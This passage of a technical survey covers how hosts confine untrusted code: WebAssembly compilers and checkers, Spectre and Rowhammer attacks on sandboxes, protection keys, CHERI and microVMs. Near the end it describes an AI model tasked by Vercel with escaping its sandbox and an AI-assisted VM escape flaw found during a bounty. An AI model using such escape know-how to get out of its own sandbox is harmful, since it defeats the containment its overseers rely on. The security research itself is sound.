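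Google added another sandbox around V8's heap, the memory that holds JavaScript objects and related data. V8 reserves a large range of addresses for the heap and the linear memories of WebAssembly programs. Objects in this range refer to one another by offsets from its start instead of ordinary pointers, and to things outside it by their positions in a protected table. An attacker who corrupts an object can change an offset, but the result still points inside the range, as a masked address does in SFI.

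This sandbox is meant to contain the effects of bugs elsewhere in V8, including some compiler bugs. V8's compilers must still generate code that follows the rules for offsets and tables, and Chrome does not check the machine code before running it. Chrome also runs web pages in processes with few permissions, so an attacker who escapes from V8 usually needs another flaw to take over the computer.

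### Checking the compiled code

A host can remove the compiler from its trusted computing base by checking the compiler's output, as Native Client did. VeriWasm does this for WebAssembly that a host has compiled to machine code in advance. UCSD CNS's *Building a Safety Verifier for WASM* (2020) says that VeriWasm divides isolation into simpler properties and checks each one. VeriWasm's developers verified the method in Coq. They used VeriWasm to check 101 programs from Fastly's servers and two libraries from Firefox, and to rediscover bugs in other SFI systems.

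VeriWasm checked about 10 functions per second. The Firefox libraries took less than three minutes each, and the Fastly programs took a median of six and a half minutes. RockSalt is far faster because Native Client's compiler put guards in a fixed form, while an ordinary WebAssembly compiler may rearrange its guards or omit those its analysis finds unnecessary. VeriWasm must therefore infer what the registers contain, which makes it more like the eBPF verifier. A company that checks a customer's program once before running it for weeks could probably accept the delay, but someone waiting for a web page could not.

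*Constant-Time Wasmtime, for Real This Time* describes a similar tool, JANT, that instead checks whether a program's running time depends on secret data. JANT inspects Cranelift's ARM64 output and has about 1,200 lines of Java, plus the analysis software it builds on. Its developers chose to check the output because they thought it infeasible to review every line of Wasmtime and Cranelift after each update. Such a check also doesn't go out of date when someone changes a lowering rule, since it examines the code the new rule produces.

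### Compilers designed for confinement

Another option is to use a compiler with a built-in guarantee of confinement. Dejaeghere and colleagues mention two such compilers, vWasm and rWasm, by Jay Bosamiya and colleagues, which appeared in 2022.

vWasm is written in F*, a programming language that supports machine-checked proofs. Its proof establishes that the compiled program stays inside its sandbox. It does not establish that the program computes the right result, which would take much more work and which confinement does not require. This is a smaller goal than CompCert's.

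rWasm translates WebAssembly into safe Rust, and the ordinary Rust compiler then produces the machine code. The Rust version represents linear memory as an array, so an access outside it stops the program. This needs no new proof, but the host has to trust the Rust compiler, as it does with Rex. In Bosamiya and colleagues' tests, programs compiled with vWasm ran faster than they did in interpreters, and rWasm was competitive with compilers designed for speed.

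Both compile a program before it runs. Compilers that generate code during execution are harder to verify because they must also manage changes to running code. *SafeJIT* (2026) presents an engine of this kind that its developers verified down to the machine code, including optimisations that rely on guesses about how a program will behave.

### A formal definition of the language

All of these proofs need a precise definition of what a WebAssembly program means. Mathematical rules have defined WebAssembly's types and each step of execution from the start. *A Program Logic for First-Order Encapsulated WebAssembly* (2018) reports that Conrad Watt had already put the whole definition into a proof assistant and proved the type system sound. His work also produced a verified validator and exposed mistakes in the draft standard, which the designers corrected. The group that maintains WebAssembly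 requires a formal specification for every addition to the language.

The soundness theorem means that a validated program has either finished, trapped or can take another step. It can never reach a state that the rules don't cover, such as adding an integer to a floating-point number. In *Iris-Wasm*, Rao, Georges and colleagues built a logic on such a definition for proving properties of programs made of several modules, including how those modules interact.

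The theorem applies to WebAssembly as the rules define it, so it doesn't cover Cranelift's machine code. Cranelift's intermediate representation had no definition, so McLoughlin and colleagues wrote one to connect the two. They copied parts line by line from WebAssembly's specification and worked out the rest from the compiler's code and conversations with its developers. A mistake in this definition could make Arrival accept a faulty compiler rule. The researchers expect future tools will be able to generate much of the definition automatically from WebAssembly's own.

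## Do Spectre and Rowhammer defeat checked confinement?

The proofs described so far all rest on a model of the processor. In RockSalt's model, the processor runs one instruction at a time, and memory changes only when an instruction writes to it. Real hardware departs from both assumptions. Fast processors guess where a program will go next and run instructions from there in advance, which Spectre attacks exploit. Rowhammer attacks flip bits in some memory chips by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. Either attack can succeed even if the checker has no bugs.

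### How a wrong guess leaves a trace

A read from main memory can take hundreds of processor cycles. If a conditional jump depends on the value being read, the processor predicts from past behaviour which way the jump will go and continues along that path instead of waiting. This is called speculative execution. The processor keeps the results if the prediction was right. Otherwise it discards them and returns to the jump, and the registers and memory look as if the wrong path had never run.

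When the processor discards a wrong guess, however, it doesn't undo changes to its cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Data it read on the wrong path stays in the cache. A program can detect this by timing its reads, because reading cached data is much faster than reading main memory.

Suppose a sandboxed program has a function that reads entry *i* of a 16-byte array, after checking that *i* is below 16. The function then uses the byte it read to choose one of 256 entries in a second array. The program calls this function many times with valid values of *i*, so the processor comes to predict that the check will pass. Then it passes an *i* of 5,000, where the host keeps a secret byte with the value 83:

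```
on the wrong path                     after the processor discards its guess
reads the host's byte, 83             the register no longer holds 83
reads entry 83 of the second array    entry 83 is still in the cache
```

The program now times a read of each entry in the second array. The read of entry 83 is faster than the rest, so the secret byte was 83. The bounds check was present and correct, and the processor committed no instruction that read outside the program's array.

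Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019), in *Spectre is here to stay*, reported on Google's work to attack and defend V8, its JavaScript engine. They found that untrusted code could use Spectre attacks to read all the memory in its address space. Their C++ attack leaked more than 1 KB per second with 99.99% accuracy, and their JavaScript attack leaked more than 10 bytes per second with only a coarse clock.

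Spectre partly defeats confinement because it lets untrusted code read the host's secrets. It can't corrupt the host directly, since the processor discards speculative writes, but an attacker who reads a password may not need to.

Mcilroy and colleagues argue that the problem affects even processors that work correctly, so it isn't a bug in particular chips. A processor is correct if its registers and memory always match what the instruction manual describes. Many internal states, with different data in the cache, can have the same register and memory contents, but they differ in speed because the purpose of a cache is speed. Any program with a clock can therefore learn something about the internal state. Making the clock coarser doesn't solve this, because the program can amplify small timing differences until even a coarse clock shows them.

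### Why a mask is better than a test

The bounds check failed because the processor could continue past it without waiting for the result. A mask is harder to bypass because the read uses the masking instruction's output as its address, so the processor must compute the mask before it can start the read. In the earlier SFI example, the stray pointer 0x7F123456 becomes 0x21123456 even when the processor is running down the wrong path. Wahbe and colleagues chose masks for speed, long before anyone knew of this advantage. A sandbox that guards only writes loses it, because its reads are not masked.

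V8's developers added similar protection to array reads. The compiled code multiplies the index by 1 if it is in bounds and by 0 if it isn't, without using a jump. A more general version reserves a register that holds 1. After each conditional jump, the code recomputes the condition and sets this register to 0 if the processor has taken the wrong path. It multiplies the address of every read by the register, so all reads on a wrong path go to address 0. Mcilroy and colleagues proved that this works in a model that includes mispredicted conditional jumps.

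But a mask works only if the processor runs it, and Spectre variant 2 can make the processor skip it during speculation (the bounds-check attack is variant 1). Processors predict the destinations of indirect jumps, and to save space they store only part of each address. On the Intel chips that Mcilroy and colleagues describe, two jumps with the same lower 32 address bits could share a prediction. An attacker could therefore train the processor to jump almost anywhere within 4 GiB, including past a mask or into the middle of an instruction. Native Client's bundles don't prevent this, because the processor follows its prediction before it has computed the masked destination. A dedicated register like the one in LFI should help inside the sandbox, since it holds a legal address even if the processor skips the guard, but it can't help if the predicted jump lands in the host's own code.

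Variant 4 exploits a different guess, that a read and an earlier unfinished write use different addresses. The processor may then run the read first, and if the guess is wrong, the read returns an old value. Suppose compiled code masks an address, saves it on the stack and reloads it later. The reload may briefly return whatever was in that stack slot before, which could be a number the attacker chose. Mcilroy and colleagues write that "Variant 4 defeats everything we could think of". Protecting stack slots alone would have required them to redesign the back end of V8's optimising compiler, with no guarantee of covering every case.

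Compilers can also remove these extra masks by mistake, because the masks never change anything in normal execution and so look redundant. A V8 engineer once added an optimisation that unintentionally deleted them. A checker that inspected the finished machine code could have caught this.

### eBPF in the 2018 disclosures

Researchers made Spectre public in January 2018. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) reported that it violated the assumptions behind security methods including static analysis and just-in-time compilation, both of which eBPF relied on.

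Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero, who had found the flaws independently, used eBPF in his demonstrations. To read kernel memory this way, an attacker needs the kernel to contain a bounds check followed by suitable reads. eBPF let ordinary users supply that code, and the verifier accepted it because it was safe in normal execution. Horn read about 2,000 bytes of kernel memory per second from an ordinary account. In a separate variant 2 attack, he used the kernel's eBPF interpreter to read a host's memory from inside a virtual machine. Linux then added an option to build the kernel without the interpreter.

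### Browsers turn to separate processes

V8's developers measured what their defences cost. The WebAssembly figure is for WebAssembly code, and the others are for Octane, a JavaScript benchmark:

| Defence | Running time compared with unprotected code |
|---|---|
| A barrier at every branch, which makes the processor wait | 2.8 times |
| Code that avoids ordinary prediction of indirect jumps | 1.52 times |
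| Masking array indexes | 1.10 times |
| The reserved register, applied to all reads | 1.19 times |
| Masking WebAssembly memory addresses | 1.1 to 1.2 times |

None of these defences stops variant 4, and the millions of lines of C++ in the browser would have needed protection too. Chrome used some of them in versions 64 to 67, then relied on site isolation, which runs pages from different websites in different processes. Even if a page can read its whole address space, it finds no other site's data there. Google said in 2018 that site isolation increased Chrome's memory use by about 10% to 13%.

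McIlroy and colleagues concluded that no known software defence was comprehensive on the processors of the time. Their evidence is strong for a browser, which combines a complicated language with a huge trusted runtime. It is weaker for simpler sandboxes, whose compilers can control almost every instruction that runs. Separate processes don't give complete protection either, because an attacker may be able to train the processor so that another process mispredicts and leaks its secrets.

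### Swivel's protection for WebAssembly

Cloud companies that run thousands of customers' WebAssembly programs in one process would lose much of the benefit if each program needed a separate process. In *Swivel*, Disselkoen, Moghimi and colleagues (2021) tried to protect such programs by changing the compiler instead.

WebAssembly compilers confine most memory accesses without a conditional jump, but for indirect calls, the compiled code uses one to check the index into the function table. If the processor mispredicts that jump, it can read a destination from beyond the table and continue at an address the attacker chose. Disselkoen and colleagues built a working attack of this kind on Lucet, a WebAssembly compiler and runtime.

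Swivel compiles a program into linear blocks, which are straight runs of instructions with jumps only at the end. Each block masks all its own memory accesses, so they are masked even if the processor predicts the wrong block. PittSFIeld and Native Client similarly kept each guard with the instruction it protected, but Swivel's approach also works during speculation. The software-only version keeps return addresses on a separate stack and avoids the x86 return instruction, because the processor predicts return addresses separately.

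Masks don't stop one customer's program from training the processor to make another customer's program leak its own data, because the victim is reading memory it is allowed to read. Swivel can defend against this in two ways. The first is to place each sandbox at a random address and clear stored predictions for indirect jumps whenever control enters or leaves a sandbox, which makes the attack roughly as hard as one between separate processes. The second is to turn every conditional jump into an indirect one, because software can clear the predictions for indirect jumps but can't directly clear those for conditional jumps.

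On the parts of the SPEC 2006 benchmark that WebAssembly can run, Swivel's randomised software version was at most 10.3% slower than unprotected code. The stricter software version was 47.3% slower on average and 86.1% slower at worst. Using barriers instead made programs take 1.8 to 7.3 times as long to run. Another version of Swivel, which uses security features of newer Intel processors, was at most 6.1% slower with randomisation, but its strict form was 96.3% slower on average.

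Swivel handles only the processor's wrong predictions about where a program goes next, so variant 4 is outside its scope. It also depends on a correct compiler and runtime, and most versions require the operator to turn off hyperthreading, the feature that lets two threads share a core. These conditions are substantial but narrower than those Mcilroy and colleagues faced in a browser.

### Checking paths that should never run

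Linux first responded in 2018 by masking indexes into eBPF arrays, and in 2019 it extended the protection to pointer arithmetic. This was not enough because the verifier skipped paths it had shown to be impossible, which the processor could still run speculatively. Dejaeghere and colleagues mention that Kirzner and Morrison exploited a verifier flaw to build a program that could read arbitrary kernel memory through Spectre.

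Since 2021, the verifier has also followed the mispredicted side of jumps in programs loaded without sufficient privileges. At first it rejected a program if it found anything unsafe there. *Mitigate Spectre v1 using barriers* (Gerhorst, 2025) reported that this affected 31% to 54% of the programs in 364 compiled files from projects such as Cilium. To use such programs without extra privileges, an administrator had to turn off the kernel's Spectre protections.

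Gerhorst proposed adding a barrier instead, and Linux adopted the change in 2025. An example in the patch notes has two conditional jumps, both of which always go to the end of the program:

```
line 1    jump to line 5 (condition always true)
line 2    call a function
line 3    jump to line 5 (condition always true)
line 4    do something unsafe
line 5    stop
```

In normal execution, the program always goes straight from line 1 to line 5. A processor that mispredicts the first jump could briefly run line 2, and one that mispredicts both could run line 4. If the verifier finds a problem in the function that line 2 calls, it now inserts a barrier just before line 2. The processor can't run anything after the barrier until it has resolved the first jump and detected the misprediction, so the verifier can stop checking that path at the barrier.

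Spectre protections increased the running time of programs that trace events or sample the stack by between 0% and 62%. A network load balancer was 14% slower for the SCTP protocol and not significantly slower for TCP. The new slowdown affects only programs that the verifier would previously have rejected, so it is worthwhile for their users.

The security of the change depends on the processor. Gerhorst relied on the Intel, AMD, ARM and PowerPC manuals for what their barriers do. Some of the kernel's JIT compilers don't generate a barrier, so on those processors the verifier now accepts programs it used to reject. In notes on the main patch, Gerhorst suggested that only MIPS chips might become less secure, but said it was unclear which of the remaining architectures were vulnerable.

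RISC-V was not among those with a barrier. According to SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026), researchers have since shown that several RISC-V processors are vulnerable to all major Spectre variants, and on one they read 338 bytes of kernel memory per second. Gerhorst's estimate therefore looks too optimistic, although the risk applies only where people without full privileges can load eBPF programs. Linux has accepted some patches in response to the findings.

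The verifier can also put barriers in the wrong places. It needs them after some stack writes to prevent variant 4 attacks. In *Fix stack slot index for Spectre v4 nospec checks*, Gui (2026) found that the verifier numbered the bytes of a stack slot differently when deciding whether to add a barrier than when recording the write. If a program cleared the lower half of a slot and then wrote to the upper half, the second write could lack its barrier. Gui did not claim that the bug was exploitable. The affected programs include those loaded by services with CAP_BPF but not CAP_PERFMON, so these defences still matter on systems where ordinary users can't load eBPF.

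### New processor flaws in 2025 and 2026

Processor makers have added hardware defences, but researchers keep finding gaps in them. *Training Solo* (2025), from the VUSec group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, reported that direct jumps on some Intel processors could influence predictions for indirect jumps. The defences depended on this being impossible. VUSec's attack read kernel memory at 17 KB per second. *Exploiting Inaccurate Branch History in Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) describes other errors in branch prediction and demonstrates Chimera, an attack that uses eBPF.

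VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) targets JIT compilers. When a compiler replaces old machine code with new code in the same memory, the processor runs the new instructions but may keep its old predictions about where jumps go. A program can therefore make the processor jump speculatively to a position that was valid in the old code but falls in the middle of an instruction in the new code. This can happen even if the verifier checked both programs correctly and the compiler translated both correctly.

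VUSec analysed compilers in Firefox, Oracle's GraalVM and Linux, and built two complete attacks on Linux. Turning off unprivileged eBPF does not prevent the attacks, because they use the older BPF filters that ordinary users can still load. Lutomirski had warned in 2019 that restricting eBPF could only partly reduce speculation attacks because of these filters. OpenNET's *BTR* (2026) reports that the attack worked on Ubuntu 24.04 with default settings. On an Intel machine it leaked 8 bytes per second, enough to obtain the administrator's password hash in three to five minutes.

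Cloudflare Workers, a commercial sandbox that runs programs from different customers inside one process, was also vulnerable. In August 2026, *Remote Spectre Attack Leaks Cloudflare Worker JWT* (Jungco, 2026) reported that researchers had leaked a login token from one customer's program to another's. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) describes Spectre attacks in the cloud that use remote timers, so taking accurate clocks away from sandboxed programs is not enough to stop them. Cloudflare says in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* (2026) that it reassessed the threat in 2024 and 2025 and has added new defences.

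One response is to include speculation in the formal model. *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (2026) presents Spectector, a tool that tests whether speculation reveals anything that normal execution doesn't. The property has roughly this form, for any two starting states *s* and *t* that differ only in their secrets:

*normal*(*s*) = *normal*(*t*) implies *speculative*(*s*) = *speculative*(*t*)

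Here *normal* means what an attacker can observe without speculation, and *speculative* means what the attacker can observe with it. The function in the 83 example fails because changing the secret byte changes which entry is cached. The framework can combine models of several kinds of speculation, which matters because some leaks need two kinds at once. But a proof covers only the mechanisms in its model. Processor makers keep many details secret, and a model written before *Branch Target Reuse* would probably have left out predictions that remain after the code that produced them is gone.

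### Rowhammer changes code after the check

Native Client's validator also assumed that code would not change after it was checked. Seaborn and Dullien (2015), in an article for Google's Project Zero, showed how a program could break this assumption without writing to its code.

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge and refresh it about every 64 milliseconds. The cells are so close together that repeatedly accessing one row can make charge leak from cells in the next row. If enough charge leaks before the refresh, a bit can change from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Seaborn and Dullien found this fault, called Rowhammer, in some of the laptops they tested.

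Seaborn and Dullien's program filled 250 MB of its sandbox with copies of Native Client's guarded jump, all of which the validator accepted. It then used ordinary reads to disturb the memory holding them. Each copy ended in the two-byte jump FF E0. Changing one bit could turn this into FF E1, which, as in the RockSalt example, jumps through a register that the guard has not masked. The altered jump could land in the middle of an instruction and run a hidden system call. Google's validator would have rejected FF E1 in a new program, but it did not check the code again after loading it. The program could read its own code, so it searched for a useful change and kept trying if it found none. It could use 13% of the possible bit changes, and Seaborn and Dullien thought that more work would raise this figure.

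Google changed the validator to forbid CLFLUSH, an instruction that removes data from the cache, which the attack used to make repeated reads reach the memory chip. This blocked the known attack but did not fix the faulty memory, and Seaborn and Dullien warned that other access patterns might work. Later in 2015, Daniel Gruss and colleagues caused bit flips from JavaScript, which has no such instruction. A portable version of Native Client gave some extra protection because programs arrived as bytecode, so an attacker could not choose the machine instructions directly.

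Rowhammer threatens sandboxes less often than Spectre because it depends on the particular memory chips, but it can do more damage because it changes what the program does. Rechecking the code periodically would reduce the risk but not remove it, because a program could use an altered jump before the next check. Running the program in its own process would not have been a reliable defence either. In a second attack, Seaborn and Dullien used an ordinary Linux program to alter the page tables that keep processes apart, giving the program access to all of the machine's physical memory.

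## Can hardware isolation replace the checker?

Page tables, which Seaborn and Dullien's second attack altered, are the most common form of hardware isolation. The processor checks them on every memory access, so untrusted code needs no guards. But switching between processes is slow, and the faster mechanisms also have limits. Hardware can replace the checker only if untrusted code cannot change its own permissions. If an ordinary instruction can change them, the host still has to check the code for that instruction before running it.

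### Segment registers on 64-bit x86

Native Client's segments had this weakness on 32-bit x86, so its validator rejected instructions that changed them. Narayan, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Segue & ColorGuard* that AMD removed most of segmentation when it designed the 64-bit version of x86, because popular operating systems made little use of it. Two segment registers, FS and GS, remain. The processor still adds the address in the register to the address being accessed, but no longer checks the access against a limit. Linux uses FS for data that belongs to a single thread, which leaves GS free.

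Segue, a technique by Narayan and colleagues, stores the start of a WebAssembly program's linear memory in GS. A sandboxed read then takes one instruction instead of two:

```
without Segue    mov ebx, ebx            clears the upper half of RBX
                 mov r10, [rax + rbx]    reads at RAX plus what is left

with Segue       mov r10, gs:[ebx]       does both
```

The first version uses the same guard as 64-bit Native Client. In the second, writing `ebx` inside the brackets makes the processor use only the lower 32 bits of RBX. Segue also frees RAX for other uses. Garfinkel and Yedidia (2025) report that the same technique cut LFI's overhead on x86-64 from about 15% to about 7%.

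Segue reduces the guard's overhead, but the 32-bit address and the unmapped memory around the sandbox still confine the program, and a WebAssembly host still has to trust its compiler. LFI also needs an ordinary register for jumps, because x86-64 cannot add a segment's address to the destination of a jump. On most processors since 2011, an ordinary program can change GS without calling the kernel. This helps the runtime switch quickly between sandboxes, but a machine-code checker must therefore reject the instruction that changes GS.

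### Memory protection keys

Intel added memory protection keys to its server processors in 2017, and AMD followed in 2021. Each page of memory has a key from 0 to 15. The PKRU register determines which keys the running code may read or write, and the processor checks it on every access without slowing it down. Only the kernel can change a page's key, but any program can change PKRU with the WRPKRU instruction.

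Changing PKRU is fast because it involves neither the kernel nor the page tables. Vahldiek-Oberwagner, Elnikety and colleagues (2018), in *ERIM*, compared the cost of a call and return under several mechanisms:

| Operation | Processor cycles |
|---|---|
| Direct call with no switch | 8 |
| Direct call with a switch of keys each way | 69 |
| Simple system call | 152 |
| Call that switches a virtual machine's page tables | 332 |
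| Switch between "light-weight contexts", which use the kernel's page tables | 6,050 |

ERIM divides a program into a small trusted part, such as the code that handles encryption keys in a web server, and an untrusted part. The trusted part's memory has its own key, which stays closed while untrusted code runs. The only way in is through a call gate:

```
WRPKRU     opens the trusted memory
call       goes to a fixed entry point in the trusted part
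WRPKRU     closes the trusted memory
compare    stops the program if the memory is still open
```

Hostile code may jump to any of these lines. If it jumps to the first, it opens the memory, but control passes immediately to the trusted part. If it jumps to the second WRPKRU with a value that would open the memory, the comparison stops the program. The call gate is safe, but one WRPKRU anywhere else in the program could let the untrusted part open the memory and keep running.

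### Why ERIM needs a code scanner

For this reason, ERIM scans code before the program can run it. WRPKRU is the byte sequence 0F 01 EF, which on x86 can also occur inside a longer instruction. ERIM does not restrict where untrusted code jumps, so it has to look for this sequence at every byte position. It also looks for XRSTOR, another instruction that can change PKRU, and accepts it only if a check follows.

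In Native Client, such a search would probably have rejected too many safe programs, but ERIM looks for just two instructions, each three bytes long, and they rarely occur by accident. Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues searched 204,370 program files from five Linux distributions and found 1,213 occurrences in code. A standard tool could disassemble 1,023 of these, and their software rewrote them all. For instance, an addition whose constant contains the forbidden bytes can become two additions with the same sum:

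```
before    add ebx, 0x00EF010F    81 C3 0F 01 EF 00

after     add ebx, 0x00EF0000    81 C3 00 00 EF 00
          add ebx, 0x0000010F    81 C3 0F 01 00 00
```

The scanner took at most 6.2 microseconds per 4 KB page, and 17.7 milliseconds for the largest program tested. ERIM must also intercept any attempt to make new memory executable, or a program could pass the scan and then load a WRPKRU instruction. Native Client's runtime had to prevent the same attack after Dowd and Hawkes replaced checked code with unchecked code.

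ERIM's runtime library, including the scanner, has 569 lines, about as small as the checkers for software fault isolation. The host must also trust the kernel, the trusted part of the program and the list of its entry points. In return, the untrusted part runs at full speed. When Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues used ERIM to protect the encryption keys for each connection to the NGINX web server, throughput fell by at most 4.8% in their main test, even with more than a million switches per second. Throughput fell by up to 14.4% with an alternative that switches a virtual machine's page tables, and by up to 65% with light-weight contexts.

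A program that contains no WRPKRU instruction may still be able to get around the keys. Narayan and colleagues note that earlier sandboxes that relied only on keys had trouble controlling unsafe instructions and system calls. The kernel reads and writes memory on behalf of programs, and if a system call does this without checking the keys, a program can use it to reach memory that it could not access directly. A sandbox based on keys therefore needs to filter system calls too, and the filter has to be updated as the kernel changes.

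### Sharing 15 keys among many sandboxes

Reserving one key for the host leaves only 15, far too few for a company that runs thousands of customers' programs in one process. ColorGuard, the other technique by Narayan and colleagues, solves this for WebAssembly by reusing keys.

Many WebAssembly runtimes reserve 8 GiB of mostly unused addresses for each program, 2 GiB more than Wasmtime, which leaves room for 16,384 programs in a process. ColorGuard puts other sandboxes in the unused space and gives them different keys. With sandboxes of 1 GiB, the layout looks like this:

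```
sandbox    1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   9   10
key        1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   1   2
```

While sandbox 1 runs, PKRU allows only key 1 in this area. If the program reads past the end of its memory, it reaches a sandbox with another key and the processor stops it. Sandbox 9 has the same key as sandbox 1, but it starts 8 GiB away, farther than a correctly compiled access can reach. With smaller sandboxes and all 15 keys, a process can hold about 250,000 programs. ColorGuard avoids both problems of sandboxes that rely only on keys, because WebAssembly programs can't make system calls directly and can contain WRPKRU only if the compiler puts it there.

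ColorGuard still depends on the compiler. In the 2023 Cranelift flaw, a shift of two places could make an address 4, 8 or 12 GiB too high. In the layout above, the keys would stop accesses that were 4 or 12 GiB too high, but an access 8 GiB too high would reach a sandbox with the same key. An attacker could choose a number that produced that error.

The runtime also has to calculate the layout correctly, and mistakes in this part of Wasmtime had often caused security flaws. Wasmtime's developers fuzzed the new code and found no errors, but still weren't confident in it. Narayan and colleagues then formally verified 133 lines of it in about two weeks. They found an addition that could silently give the wrong size and four missing checks on the sizes the code accepted.

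### CHERI capabilities

CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, attaches permissions to pointers instead of pages. On a 64-bit processor, each CHERI pointer, called a capability, is 128 bits long and contains an address, the bounds of the memory it may access, and permissions such as reading and writing. A separate tag bit, which programs cannot write directly, records whether the capability is valid.

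Suppose a program asks for an array of 200 bytes and receives this capability:

```
address        0x21001000
lower bound    0x21001000
upper bound    0x210010C8
permissions    read, write
tag            valid
```

If the program adds 250 to the address, the result, 0x210010FA, is past the upper bound, so the processor stops any read or write through it. If the program instead overwrites the address in memory with 0x7F123456, which belongs to the host, the processor clears the tag, and the result no longer works as a pointer. The program can make a weaker capability, for example one that can only read the first 16 bytes, and pass it to an untrusted library. The library can't extend the bounds or add write permission, because no instruction available to it can do either.

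Unlike protection keys, CHERI needs no code scanner, because hostile code can't create a capability for the host's memory even if it contains arbitrary bytes or jumps into the middle of its own instructions. CHERI is also stricter than software fault isolation, which lets a program overwrite anything in its own sandbox. It doesn't impose a small limit on the number of sandboxes, and switching between them doesn't require new page tables.

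The host still has to trust the software that hands out capabilities, including the kernel and the memory allocator. If the allocator sets the bounds too wide, the processor enforces the wrong bounds. Freed memory is a harder problem. When a program frees the 200-byte array, the allocator may give the same memory to another part of the program while old copies of the capability are still valid. Nyman and Gülmez (2026) explain in *Scaling CHERI Use After Free Protection to Millions of Allocations* that revoking capabilities requires finding where they are in memory. The system therefore has to sweep memory and clear the tags of the old copies. Newer designs save time by sweeping only pages that contain capabilities.

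CHERI's adoption has been slowed by the complexity it adds to processors and its incompatibility with existing software, according to *Cryptographic Least Privilege Enforcement*. Capabilities are twice as long as ordinary 64-bit pointers, so programs with many pointers need more memory. Developers also usually have to recompile their code and sometimes change it. Arm built a prototype processor called Morello for researchers, and a RISC-V task group wrote a specification for CHERI extensions in 2025, but the processors in ordinary PCs, phones and servers do not yet support CHERI.

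### Smaller changes to processors

Hardware-assisted Fault Isolation (HFI) is a proposal for a much smaller change. The processor would hold the boundaries of a few memory regions in special registers and check accesses against them, much as processors once did with segments. HFI could speed up WebAssembly or confine existing machine code without recompiling it, and it is also designed to prevent Spectre attacks from inside a sandbox. It would remove the need for the guards and perhaps for the machine-code checker, but cloud companies can't use it until someone builds processors that support it.

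Some chips already include ARM's memory tagging extension, which gives each 16-byte block of memory a four-bit tag. Each pointer also carries a tag, in bits that the address doesn't use, and the processor can stop an access if the two tags differ. *Cryptographic Least Privilege Enforcement* notes that such extensions need few hardware changes and are largely invisible to software. But there are only 16 tags, so a stray pointer can match by chance, and hostile machine code can write any tag into its pointers. Memory tagging is good at catching mistakes, but it can confine hostile code only if a compiler or checker controls the tags.

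### How a virtual machine confines its guest

A virtual machine gives untrusted code what appears to be a whole computer, with its own kernel. The guest is the software inside the virtual machine, and the hypervisor is the software on the host that runs it. The processor translates each of the guest's addresses twice:

```
address in a guest program         0x00401000
after the guest's page tables      0x00305000
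after the host's page tables       0x9C305000
```

A hostile guest kernel can change the first translation but not the second, so it can't access memory outside the pages the host has given it. If it tries to use a privileged instruction that could affect the host, the processor passes control to the hypervisor. As with CHERI, nobody needs to inspect the guest's code.

Tan rates virtual machines as having no overhead on individual instructions but very high overhead for switching, because each switch involves two operating systems. Virtual machines need no special compiler and no changes to programs, which suits AI agents because they often install packages, compile code and run whatever tools a task requires. An agent may work for minutes inside one virtual machine, so the switching overhead matters little. The cloud company Vercel (2026) wrote that microVMs, small virtual machines that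 start quickly, had become the standard way for agents to run untrusted code.

Vercel Sandbox uses Firecracker, a program that runs microVMs on Linux. Each sandbox has its own guest kernel, and the customer's code runs in a container inside the microVM. Vercel doesn't count the container as a security boundary and assumes that an attacker already controls everything inside the microVM, including the guest kernel. A firewall on the host, out of the guest's reach, limits which network destinations the code can contact.

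### The Vercel challenge and PwnEscape

From 18 August to 1 September 2026, Vercel offered researchers up to $50,000 per report, and up to $1 million in total, for breaking out of its sandbox. It paid only for attacks demonstrated on a running sandbox. Vercel's chief technology officer had earlier told an open-weight AI model without safeguards to try to break out. The model did not escape, but it mapped the guest kernel, built a virtual machine for testing and wrote a fuzzer.

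Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found a critical flaw during the challenge, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the main reasoning engine. The flaw, nicknamed PwnEscape, was in the host Linux kernel's networking code, which handles packets from guests. It was not in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, according to AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026). It came from code added in 2008 and 2010, so it had been in the kernel for at most about 18 years.

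Yibelo showed that a guest could read some of the host's memory on Vercel's production systems. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that Yibelo crashed a host and took control of one only in the laboratory, on machines set up to match Vercel's. According to Vercel, no report in the challenge showed anyone reading a customer's files, secrets or application data. No attacks outside the challenge were known when Yibelo disclosed the flaw.

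In PwnEscape, the processor kept the guest's memory separate as intended, but the guest also needed a network connection, and the host software that provided it had a flaw. This repeats a pattern from Native Client, where Rohlf found more flaws in the browser interfaces than in the inner sandbox.

### Comparing the trusted software

The mechanisms compare as follows:

| Mechanism | What the processor enforces | Number of sandboxes | Cost of a switch | Main software the host must trust |
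|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment registers on x86-64 | Nothing; it only adds the starting address | As many as fit in the address space | Low | Checker or compiler, and runtime |
| Protection keys | Access to pages by key | 15 besides the host, unless sandboxes share keys | About 60 cycles for a call and return | Code scanner or compiler, and kernel |
| CHERI | Bounds and permissions of each pointer | No small fixed limit | Low | Kernel and memory allocator |
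| Virtual machines | Which host pages the guest can reach | As many as fit in memory | Very high | Hypervisor and host kernel |

The amount of trusted code an attacker can reach from inside the sandbox matters more than the total amount. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code and the core of the LFI checker has 300, but these counts exaggerate the difference. Most of the kernel's code is for devices and features that a particular host doesn't use, and LFI usually runs on a large kernel too. A virtual machine must at least offer a guest kernel the devices it expects, such as a disk and a network card. A runtime for checked code can offer something much narrower, such as a call that fetches a page from an approved website, but it loses this advantage if it offers hundreds of complicated calls.

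A small checker is also easier to verify. Sotoudeh and Yedidia could test every ARM64 instruction against LFI's rules, but nobody can do anything comparable for all the Linux host code that handles guest requests. A virtual machine, however, doesn't depend on a checker's model of each instruction or on a compiler such as Cranelift, where most of Wasmtime's recent critical flaws occurred.

These differences are a good reason to use both. Suppose a host runs a WebAssembly program inside a microVM, and the program can use the network only through a narrow call. To exploit a flaw like PwnEscape, which requires control of the guest, an attacker would first have to escape from WebAssembly and then take over the guest kernel. If a Cranelift bug let the program access memory outside its linear memory, the attacker would still be inside the virtual machine.

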